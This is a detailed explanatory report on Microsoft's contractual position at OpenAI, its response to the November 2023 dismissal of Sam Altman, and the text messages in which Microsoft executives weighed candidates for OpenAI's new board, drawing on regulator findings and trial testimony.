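# Microsoft's stance on the OpenAI board after the November 2023 crisis

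## What Microsoft could and could not control at OpenAI before November 2023

In 2023 Microsoft was the largest investor in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled the whole organisation, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning to Microsoft. Altman returned within days, with Microsoft's help and a largely new board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that such surprises must not recur and privately told Altman which candidates for the new board he liked and disliked. Microsoft then held a non-voting observer's seat on the board until July 2024.

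Microsoft's position during the crisis followed from contracts it had signed between 2019 and 2023. These gave it a share of profits, a licence to OpenAI's technology, a large cloud customer and a veto over certain transactions, but very little say over who ran OpenAI.

### A nonprofit board over a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so they created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor's contract set a maximum return, which was 100 times the investment in the first round. Any return beyond the maximum belonged to the nonprofit. Later investors negotiated their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower.

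The nonprofit kept control as general partner, the partner that manages the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, who had a claim on returns but no part in management. They all signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of mission, ahead of their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any about paying investors.

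In 2023 OpenAI turned the partnership into a limited liability company, but the line of control stayed the same. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, traces it: a company named OpenAI GP LLC directed strategy and daily operations, and the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC. (Since October 2025, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, the business has been a public benefit corporation in which investors hold ordinary shares.)

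The nonprofit board's directors had no duty to earn investors a return. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," the Charter reads. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that, as a result, investors could not vote directors out the way shareholders in an ordinary company can. According to *Non-profit motives*, the board answered only to itself, and its bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members.

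Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Confino it was unusual for people who supply so much capital to have no voice in how a company uses it. But OpenAI's structure was designed to work that way, and every investor had agreed to it. Even people inside OpenAI seem to have disagreed about the directors' duties. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* recounts a report that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told one director after the dismissal that she had violated her duties by voting for it.

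### The six directors

At the start of November 2023, three of OpenAI's six directors were executives: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who had co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University.

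Toner and McCauley had the clearest public ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes reducing risks from advanced AI. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in the movement and a major funder of AI safety research, before going to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. D'Angelo and Brockman had no comparable public affiliation with the movement. Sutskever approached safety as a research problem, and from July 2023 he co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He and Altman had both signed a one-sentence public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war,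 so concern about AI risk was not limited to the outside directors.

In March 2019 OpenAI's board had eight members, including Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft director. Karnofsky left in 2021 and Hoffman in March 2023. Hoffman had been the only person on both companies' boards, though he did not represent Microsoft at OpenAI. His departure also helped shrink the board to a size at which four votes made a majority. The three independent directors therefore needed the vote of one of the executives on the board to dismiss Altman.

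### What Microsoft had paid for

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest another $1 billion. In return it got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology, according to court filings reviewed by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The filings come from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. They are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's case.

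A second deal, for up to $2 billion, followed in March 2021, but the companies did not disclose it until January 2023. The CMA blacked out the amount in its decision, but Quartz (2026), reporting on the trial of Musk's suit, also gives $2 billion. The third investment, in January 2023, was $10 billion. Part of Microsoft's spending went on data centres, which it built as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and much of the cash would probably return to Microsoft as payment for computing.

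Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology changed with each contract. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology. The CMA describes firmer terms. The 2019 agreements made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership, and the 2021 agreements let OpenAI sell some of it too. From 2023 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, except that OpenAI kept identical rights and the licence excluded certain technology.

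That last exception covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, a contested technical question. Declaring that it had would have cut Microsoft off from later models, as GeekWire notes.

Microsoft's executives did not expect the profit cap to cost the company much. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, wrote to Nadella in July 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that the real money would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a cumulative $13 billion investment, about seven times the outlay. According to GeekWire, Nadella confirmed the figures when he testified in May 2026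 and added that the return could as easily have been zero. He also said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

### The "49 per cent stake"

Microsoft's 49 per cent was a share of profits, but press reports in 2023 and 2024 often described it as a stake in OpenAI. ITPro's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft and OpenAI have a “pro-competition partnership”*, for example, reports that Microsoft holds "a 49% stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm".

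Bass and Nylen (2023), in *Microsoft says it’s not an OpenAI shareholder*, reported that Microsoft had made a deal for almost half of OpenAI's financial returns, up to a fixed cap, instead of buying a stake in the company. A spokesperson told them that Microsoft "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was entitled only to a share of distributions. *Today in the Markets* specifies that Microsoft was entitled to as much as 49 per cent of the profit of one subsidiary. A holding company owned by employees and other investors held most of that subsidiary, and the nonprofit controlled the holding company.

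Accounts differ on the order of payment. According to Siegler, a technology commentator, Microsoft was to take 75 per cent of profits until it had recovered its investment, then 49 per cent until it reached the cap. On those terms, OpenAI would have had to distribute about $17.3 billion in profit before Microsoft got its $13 billion back.

Microsoft gave Bass and Nylen that statement on the day the CMA announced it was looking into the partnership, so it had a reason to stress how little it owned. The denial was accurate about shares but left out the contractual rights that came with the money, one of which was substantial.

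### The veto over major decisions

According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, among the filings GeekWire reviewed, what the agreement called "Major Decisions" needed the consent of a majority of limited partners, with each partner's vote weighted by the money it had contributed. Merging or dissolving the company counted as a major decision, and so did restructuring it or paying money out to the partners.

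Microsoft had supplied about 85 per cent of all contributions with its $1 billion, which puts the total near $1.18 billion and everyone else's share at roughly $180 million. On these questions, including a merger, Microsoft alone could therefore decide whether the investors approved, even if every other limited partner voted the other way.

Microsoft could veto a merger or restructuring of OpenAI, but it could not force one, because the nonprofit managed the company. UK merger law similarly distinguishes the right to veto a company's policy, which may amount to influence, from the ability to determine that policy, which amounts to control. Microsoft's veto outlasted the 2019 contract in some form. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation in 2025.

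The major decisions listed in the GeekWire account did not include hiring or dismissing a chief executive, and by November 2023 Microsoft had no right to choose directors. The CMA notes in a footnote that the 2019 and 2021 agreements entitled Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit board. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements did not include it. The CMA gives no reason for the change. One director among six or more could not have blocked the dismissal, but would normally have known that a vote was coming, unless the others had excluded that director from the discussion, as they did Brockman.

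Nadella publicly defended this distance at the time. In a 2023 interview, he called Microsoft's interest "non-controlling" and said a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft CEO said OpenAI’s board was steering the ship, contradicting Musk*.

### Influence through Altman

Microsoft had influence beyond its formal rights because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's machines. The CMA concluded from internal documents that this gave Microsoft a means of exerting significant pressure. Its decision also describes a proposal OpenAI made to Microsoft in the first half of 2023 for a collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published text is heavily redacted and does not establish that Microsoft stopped it.

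Much of this influence came through OpenAI's management. Mira Murati, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2022, testified that the goal staff heard most often that year was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had called it important for securing further investment from Microsoft. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would have a paid version. Altman asked what timing he preferred, and Nadella answered that sooner was best.

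The nonprofit board was less well informed than Microsoft, which had no board seat but was discussing ChatGPT's pricing with the chief executive. Toner and McCauley, two of the directors responsible for overseeing him, testified that they had learned of the product's launch two months earlier from screenshots on Twitter.

### The dismissal

On the evening of 16 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told Murati that they were about to remove Altman and wanted her as interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon Pacific time the next day and immediately published an announcement saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving details. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

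Microsoft got the news from Murati, who called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors spoke to Altman, according to GeekWire. The CMA found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement, which is compatible with Murati's call. Confino, citing the news site Axios, wrote that Nadella had one minute's warning. The 10-to-15-minute figure has better support because it comes from the litigation record, while the Axios report dates from the first days of the crisis. On any of these timings, Microsoft could only prepare a response.

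The CMA also found that the decision had nothing to do with Microsoft or the partnership. The directors did not consult Microsoft, and OpenAI's structure did not require them to. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella testified he had been "pretty surprised, to say the least", and that a board member should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. Microsoft had committed $13 billion and had a veto over mergers, but it had spent four years dealing with OpenAI through its executives, and its main contact was Sam Altman, whom the board had just dismissed.

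## What Nadella demanded in public and how Microsoft helped Altman return

Nadella gave three interviews on Monday 20 November 2023, three days after the nonprofit board dismissed Altman. By then the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and Nadella had announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. He told all three interviewers that Microsoft wanted changes at OpenAI, but he was vague about what they should be.

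### The three interviews

On CNBC, the presenter Jon Fortt asked whether members of the current board could stay and whether Microsoft needed a seat. Nadella answered neither question, but said that "something has to change around the governance" and that Microsoft would talk to the board about it, according to CNBC's transcript (2023). Fortt then suggested that Microsoft would emerge from the crisis with more leverage over OpenAI. Nadella said he did not think of it as leverage, then described how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft's infrastructure and tools.

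Fortt also asked what Nadella could say to people who worried that profit alone would drive AI development if OpenAI's governance changed. Nadella said that companies should earn profits by solving problems for people and the planet, that Microsoft respected OpenAI's nonprofit structure, and that both companies cared about safety. He did not suggest how to protect the nonprofit board's independence.

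Emily Chang of Bloomberg Television asked Nadella whether he would seek a board seat for himself or another Microsoft executive. He said that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). "Surprises are bad," he said, objecting to changes happening "without being in the loop". He added that Microsoft would make sure some of the necessary changes took place. This answer was more specific than the one he gave CNBC, because it identified what Microsoft thought had gone wrong. It was also more forceful, because he was now promising a result at an organisation whose board he did not sit on.

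In the third interview, Nadella told the technology journalist Kara Swisher on her podcast that Microsoft was "never going to get back into a situation where we get surprised".

Being "in the loop" could mean that the directors told Microsoft about a decision shortly before announcing it, asked for its opinion while deliberating, or needed its consent. Nadella's remarks amount to a request for consultation on big decisions. He did not ask for a veto, and he left open whether Microsoft wanted a board seat. GeekWire later wrote that he had said publicly that Microsoft did not want one, but he did not say that to Fortt, and Jones also found his position unclear. Nadella said the existing directors' future was not his decision. The next day he and Kevin Scott were texting Altman their opinions of possible new directors.

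### Why the directors gave no warning

A board meant to be independent of investors may need to act without telling them. If it had to consult the largest investor before removing an executive whom that investor trusts, the investor would have time to organise against it.

Toner has called her interview on The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), her fullest account of the dismissal. She said that once the four directors had decided to replace Altman, they were sure he would do everything in his power to undermine the board if he had "any inkling" of their decision, and might stop them from acting. They therefore told almost nobody except their lawyers.

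Toner based this on Altman's past behaviour. In October 2023 she had published a co-authored research paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI and favour its competitor Anthropic. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She also said that two executives had described him to the directors as manipulative and had supplied screenshots, and that many employees feared retaliation. Daily Journal reports that in her sworn testimony she similarly described a pattern of dishonesty and resistance to oversight that led to his dismissal.

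Toner's explanation is about Altman, and she did not say that the directors regarded Microsoft as a threat. She did confirm in her deposition that they had sought no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial of Musk's lawsuit. But her reasoning applies to Microsoft too, because a director who warned Nadella would have been asking him to keep a secret from Altman, his main contact at OpenAI. The directors also had reason to doubt that Nadella would stay neutral. At 7:42 on the morning after the dismissal, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea".

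In the testimony Field and Lopatto report, McCauley gave reasons for removing Altman but did not explain the secrecy. She said people at OpenAI had copied his lying until there was "a culture of deceit". She and Toner also criticised OpenAI's governance in a joint article for *The Economist* in May 2024, which Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* mentions.

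OpenAI responded to Toner's interview through Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board. Taylor said an independent review had found that the decision to fire Altman was not based on concerns about product safety or security, PYMNTS reported. That does not contradict Toner's main complaint, that the directors could no longer believe what he told them. WilmerHale, the law firm that conducted the review, found that the directors had acted within their authority, had given key stakeholders no advance notice, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

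Nadella believed that Microsoft, as the largest investor, deserved a warning, although OpenAI's structure did not require one. In testimony reported by Courthouse News, he also complained that he could not get clear answers from the directors afterwards and said he suspected "jealousies" or poor communication.

This second complaint is harder for the directors to answer, because their reason for secrecy ended once they had told Altman. They may have been protecting the executives who had confided in them, and Toner said in 2025, in the Cognitive Revolution episode *Helen Toner*, that confidentiality duties still limited what she could say. But Nadella was deciding that weekend whether to back Altman, and the directors gave him little reason not to.

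The directors also seem to have misjudged how the staff would react. Sutskever testified in 2025 that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal. Microsoft might have warned the directors about this if they had asked, but it might also have warned Altman.

### How Microsoft gained bargaining power

Microsoft's power in the crisis came from being able to continue without OpenAI and to hire the people who worked there.

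The first part rested on Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. On the day of the dismissal, Nadella (2023) told customers in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that a long-term agreement gave Microsoft "full access to everything we need". He told Swisher more bluntly that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would still have the intellectual property rights and the capability: "We are below them, above them, around them." When Musk's lawyer presented this remark at the trial as evidence of control, Nadella said he had been talking about technology, with "below" meaning computing power, for example, and "above" meaning products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

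Microsoft then prepared a subsidiary that OpenAI's people could join. On the evening of Saturday 18 November, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith about the new company, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"). GeekWire reports that the legal work was finished and that Microsoft could file the papers when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed".

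Late on Sunday, after talks about Altman's return had failed, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. He also said in the statement that he looked forward to getting to know Shear and OpenAI's new leadership. The move was less final than it sounded. When Chang asked the next day whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee, Nadella avoided the question.

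Microsoft's offer extended beyond two executives to OpenAI's staff. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft estimated it would cost about $25 billion to hire them and match their pay and unvested equity (stakes OpenAI had promised them but they did not yet own). That was almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, or roughly $32 million for each of about 770 employees. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a higher figure from the trial, where Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. Both figures may describe the same plan, since the first is an estimate and the second a maximum.

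On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board, threatening to resign and join Microsoft's new subsidiary unless all the directors stepped down and Altman and Brockman came back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 people eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for Altman's dismissal three days earlier. The total comes from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg.

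Microsoft's offer meant the directors had to take the employees' threat to resign seriously. Employees who left could expect to keep the same colleagues and comparable pay, whereas without the offer they would have given up their unvested equity and had to find new jobs.

The offer also changed what the collapse of OpenAI would mean. A lawyer pressed Toner to resign, warning that Altman's dismissal might bring the company down. She replied that even that might "align with the mission", Fortune (2023) reports. A director could hold that view if a collapse would stop or slow work she considered unsafe. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the work at a company the nonprofit board did not control.

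The signatures are weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman. Toner told The TED AI Show that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately with a board of his choosing. She said some were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of employee shares, while others loved their team or feared what Altman might do if he came back and they had not supported him.

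Other investors were also pressing the board. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm that wanted Altman back, was due to lead that share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Jones reports that shareholders were fighting for Altman's reinstatement and considering legal action against the directors. It is unclear what a lawsuit could have achieved, given the agreements investors had signed. Thrive's position was stronger, because employees stood to lose money if the sale fell through.

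The directors looked for alternatives. Toner testified that they discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, might have taken over OpenAI. She thought the merger was worth considering among difficult options. Microsoft might well have been able to veto it.

Atkins reports that Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. No published message shows him giving the board an ultimatum. He did not need to, because the employees were already making that demand and his job offer made their threat to leave credible. According to The American Bazaar, he testified that he had to be the adult in the room and get OpenAI functioning again by helping Altman return. The UK's competition authority later examined Microsoft's part in Altman's return.

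### Public calm and private worry

Nadella said publicly that very little had changed. In his statement on the day of the dismissal, he expressed commitment to "Mira and the team" and did not mention Altman. On Monday he told CNBC, "I am exactly where I was on Friday morning." He said he was open to OpenAI's people staying there or joining Microsoft, and that Microsoft could innovate on its own.

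Under oath in May 2026, Nadella said he had been "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", which would have been bad for both companies. A group of departures had turned into talk of a new company, and he feared that recruiters would hire away the rest. In his deposition, he said that hiring Altman was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it was better than seeing the team go to a competitor. He told the jury he had wanted to "hang on to the band".

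These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft's licence protected the products it was already selling, and Nadella testified that his 2023 remarks were meant to reassure customers about those products. The licence could not guarantee that the people who built the models would build the next ones for Microsoft. But when Nadella claimed to be in the same position as on Friday, he left out that Microsoft had prepared over the weekend to spend about $25 billion on an outcome he did not want.

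His fear also helps explain the speed of the job offer. The offer put pressure on the board, but it also protected Microsoft, because Altman and Brockman could have started or joined a rival company. Murati, who had worked to bring Altman back, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Toner was more critical of Murati's role, saying in her deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the one who decided it. If Toner is right, the staff revolt was not inevitable, and Murati might have weakened it by firmly supporting the directors.

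### Altman's return

On the night of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Altman later testified that he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people, California Insider reports. Musk's lawyer pressed him about the conditions he had set, which included the removal of the old board. The directors did invite him back, but they did so when almost the whole staff was threatening to leave. In return, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman remained, Altman did not immediately regain his own seat, and he accepted an investigation into the events behind his removal. Toner pointed out that this was neither of the two outcomes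 that employees had heard were possible.

That night, Altman wrote that he was returning "with the new board and w satya's support". Nadella called the changes to the board a "first essential step" towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". He added that he had agreed with Altman and Brockman that the pair had a key role to play in OpenAI's future. He did not say what the next step should be, and Microsoft still had no seat on the board.

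## Which directors Microsoft favoured and opposed

On 21 November 2023, the day OpenAI announced Altman's return, he discussed possible directors in a text thread with Microsoft executives Nadella, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith. The thread became public in January 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, with the names of people who had not been chosen redacted. A copy with many of those names restored came out on 11 May 2026, when Nadella testified.

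### The text thread

Altman held no position at OpenAI that morning and was negotiating his return while Shear, the interim chief executive, talked to the remaining directors. Altman told Nadella and Scott that things looked "reasonably positive" for a five-member board, GeekWire reports. Summers had a seat, but the others were "still up in air".

Altman then asked whether a particular person would "be ok with you", and Nadella answered "No." This was probably Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google's cloud business. The only other candidate Nadella is known to have opposed was Bing Gordon, a games executive and partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Scott suggested Gordon but stopped after Nadella pointed out that he had spent 14 years on Amazon's board and still had ties to the company. Nadella testified that he objected to both candidates because of their links to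 companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

The executives commented on six people in the messages that GeekWire describes:

| Candidate | Background | Response from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | Scott: "strong, strong no"; Nadella also objected |
| Bing Gordon | Former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith: smart "but so mercurial" |
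| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott: "great"; Nadella liked the message |
| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television Group; Netflix director | Smith: "solid, thoughtful, calm" |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith: "incredibly smart, firm, practical"; Scott: "very reasonable" |

Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Scott suggested Amy Rao, co-chair of Human Rights Watch; Emilie Choi, president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase; Julia Hartz, co-founder of the ticketing company Eventbrite; Ciporra Herman, a former finance chief of the San Francisco 49ers football team; Maynard Webb, a former chief executive of the call-centre company LiveOps; and Jeff Weiner, a former chief executive of LinkedIn. Scott also offered to leave Microsoft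 for six months and do the job himself, adding that he was "not really serious", and Nadella gave that message a thumbs down.

By evening the proposed board had shrunk to three directors: Bret Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive but not join the board, and Taylor would handle the investigation into Altman's dismissal.

Smith thought this was too risky. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote to Altman. He did not explain why, but D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier. If D'Angelo and Taylor disagreed about Altman, Summers would have the deciding vote on the three-member board.

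Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the state of the negotiations. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella neither agreed nor refused but asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent him the number.

### What Microsoft was looking for

The executives' comments suggest that they favoured directors with no ties to Microsoft's competitors, experience of running a large organisation, and a steady temperament, though the published messages contain no list of criteria.

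Only the first of these clearly ruled anyone out. It also reflected Microsoft's interests, which overlapped with OpenAI's but were not the same. Google competed with both companies, so OpenAI had its own reasons to be wary of a former Google executive. It is less obvious that OpenAI had reason to be wary of someone from Amazon. Amazon was backing Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but it was also a cloud supplier that OpenAI might want to use, and in November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with it. Knowing Amazon well could have made a director both useful to OpenAI and unwelcome to Microsoft.

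Microsoft did not object to candidates for having ties to Microsoft. Weiner had run LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Scott mentioned Kilgore's time on LinkedIn's board while agreeing that she was a good choice. It was not improper for Microsoft to recommend people its executives knew, but a nonprofit board choosing for itself might have asked whether a director was independent of OpenAI's largest investor as well as of that investor's competitors.

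Almost all the candidates Microsoft suggested in the thread came from business. The main exceptions were Rao and Desmond-Hellmann, who had both led nonprofit organisations, though neither was known for work on AI. Smith commented mostly on character. He praised Sweeney for being calm and Kilgore for being a good listener, and criticised Summers for lacking such qualities.

### Scott's explanation of the dismissal

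These preferences match what Scott had concluded about the old board two days earlier. At 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November, he emailed Nadella, Smith and others an account of why the directors had acted, addressed to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, who needed a timeline. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) cites the record of Musk's lawsuit as the source of the email, and *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an article on an Indian trade news site, prints it in full.

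Scott mostly blamed Sutskever, who he believed had two grievances. The first was about computing power. OpenAI's research and product teams competed for staff and for the chips that train and run AI models, and researchers thought they had to wait because of ChatGPT's success. Scott thought they were wrong, because OpenAI would have had far fewer chips to share without the products. The second was personal. Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, who had worked under Sutskever, to lead research on the main models, and Pachocki was making progress on a problem that Sutskever had failed to solve.

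Scott wrote that in a normal company, an employee who lost such an argument would accept the decision or resign. Sutskever was also a founder and a director, so he could take his case to the board. Scott thought the other directors were easily persuaded because two of them were "effective altruism folks" who wanted "an infinite bag of money to build AGI-like things" to study but not use. He added that none of the directors had enough experience of "running things" or had sought advice on how to replace a chief executive.

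Scott was right that the process had gone badly, and Sutskever later blamed the board's inexperience, though D'Angelo, one of the directors Scott considered too inexperienced, was the chief executive of Quora. Scott was writing less than two days after the dismissal and had not been part of the directors' discussions. He did not mention honesty, the only reason the board had given in public. His account of who persuaded whom fits poorly with Sutskever's testimony. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reports that Sutskever wrote his report on Altman, in which he accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying", at the request of other directors.

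The remark about effective altruism was unfair to Toner and McCauley. Both later said they acted because they could not trust Altman, and Scott offered no evidence that they opposed using what OpenAI built. A director can want more caution before a release and still want the technology to be released. Half the directors who voted to dismiss Altman also had no public ties to the movement.

### Did Microsoft object to safety-minded directors?

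Scott's email is the closest thing in the published record to a Microsoft objection to directors with ties to effective altruism. But he was explaining a decision the board had already made, and he did not propose excluding such people in future. Nobody in the published thread objects to a candidate because of their views on AI safety.

Microsoft's executives suggested more than a dozen people, none of them a specialist in AI safety. No such specialist seems to have come up as a candidate, so there is only weak evidence of how Microsoft would have responded to one. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella at the trial why none of his own suggestions had a background in AI safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. He said the challenge was to give the board "the right sort of maturity" so that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

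Nadella had a low opinion of the directors who dismissed Altman. He told the court that firing a chief executive was a serious step and that, when he got no details about why they had done it, it looked to him like "amateur city".

His answer about safety is reasonable as a description of that week. OpenAI was close to losing nearly all its staff, and the independent review later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. But safety was part of the dispute. In his report, Sutskever also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra, and the directors relied partly on the report when they voted.

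Nadella wanted directors who could prevent another crisis, but the nonprofit board also had to judge whether OpenAI's work served its mission, and sometimes whether to delay or stop something profitable. Experience of running Xerox or Airbnb would help much more with preventing a crisis than with making those judgments. Microsoft was not obliged to find people for both tasks, but its suggestions would have produced a board better prepared to manage a company than to decide when it should hold back.

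### Who joined the board

Microsoft's executives got few of the people they wanted. Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection, and D'Angelo stayed on it although Scott had counted him among the directors without enough experience. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reports that Microsoft proposed 14 people, of whom only Desmond-Hellmann later joined the board.

GeekWire, which described the unredacted messages, reports that Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann. She joined the board in March 2024, almost four months after the thread. By then Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were in charge, and the published messages don't show why they chose her. As a former head of one of the world's largest charities, she would have been an obvious candidate for a nonprofit board without any help from Microsoft.

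Nobody directly replaced Toner and McCauley. Five of the six old directors, including Altman and Brockman, had left, and only two people joined. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news report from the time, notes that OpenAI expected the board to grow. But for its first months, the new board had no member who specialised in AI safety or had public ties to effective altruism.

Altman regained his own seat in 2024. Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had nothing to do with Smith's worry about his temperament. In May 2026 the nonprofit board had eight members:

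- Bret Taylor, the chair
- Adam D'Angelo
- Sam Altman
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann
- Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, chairman of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners
- Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Corporation of America

Kolter chairs the committee on AI safety. Courthouse News reports that he is the only one of the eight who does not sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company.

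### A veto or advice?

GeekWire's January article describes the thread as "something closer to a shadow veto", in which Microsoft screened the people who would oversee a charity's mission. Musk's lawyers argued similarly in court that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over the nonprofit board despite having no formal role in governing OpenAI.

Altman asked for Microsoft's approval twice, once about an individual and once about the whole board. He also thanked the executives for their trust and said he was excited to reach "a long-term configuration you can really depend on". GeekWire gives the time of that message as 2:38 p.m. but places the discussion of Summers in the evening, so it is unclear which came first. The directors' duty was to humanity, but Altman was describing their board as something an investor could rely on. He was also helping to choose the people who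 would oversee an investigation into his own conduct.

Microsoft's opinions carried more weight than ordinary advice that week because its job offer had made the staff's threat to leave credible. Musk's lawyers presented the thread as part of a longer pattern in which each contract gave Microsoft more access and control, including the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. GeekWire reports that they also got Nadella to acknowledge that he was not aware of the nonprofit whose directors he had been discussing having any full-time employees before March 2026, or of any grants or research it had produced.

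Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. He said that he often makes suggestions and that these were only suggestions. The outcome broadly supports his account, since none of Microsoft's 14 names was on the first board and Smith's objection did not keep Summers off it. The old directors also formally decided to bring Altman back. Sutskever called it "a Hail Mary" and voted for it because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

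The names released in May make the veto look less significant than it did in January. Nadella's objection to Gordon was a response to a suggestion from Scott, his colleague at Microsoft, and OpenAI may never have considered Gordon. Greene is therefore the only known candidate Microsoft rejected who seems to have been proposed by someone outside the company. Her absence from the board is weak evidence that Microsoft blocked her, because almost none of the people the executives praised joined it either.

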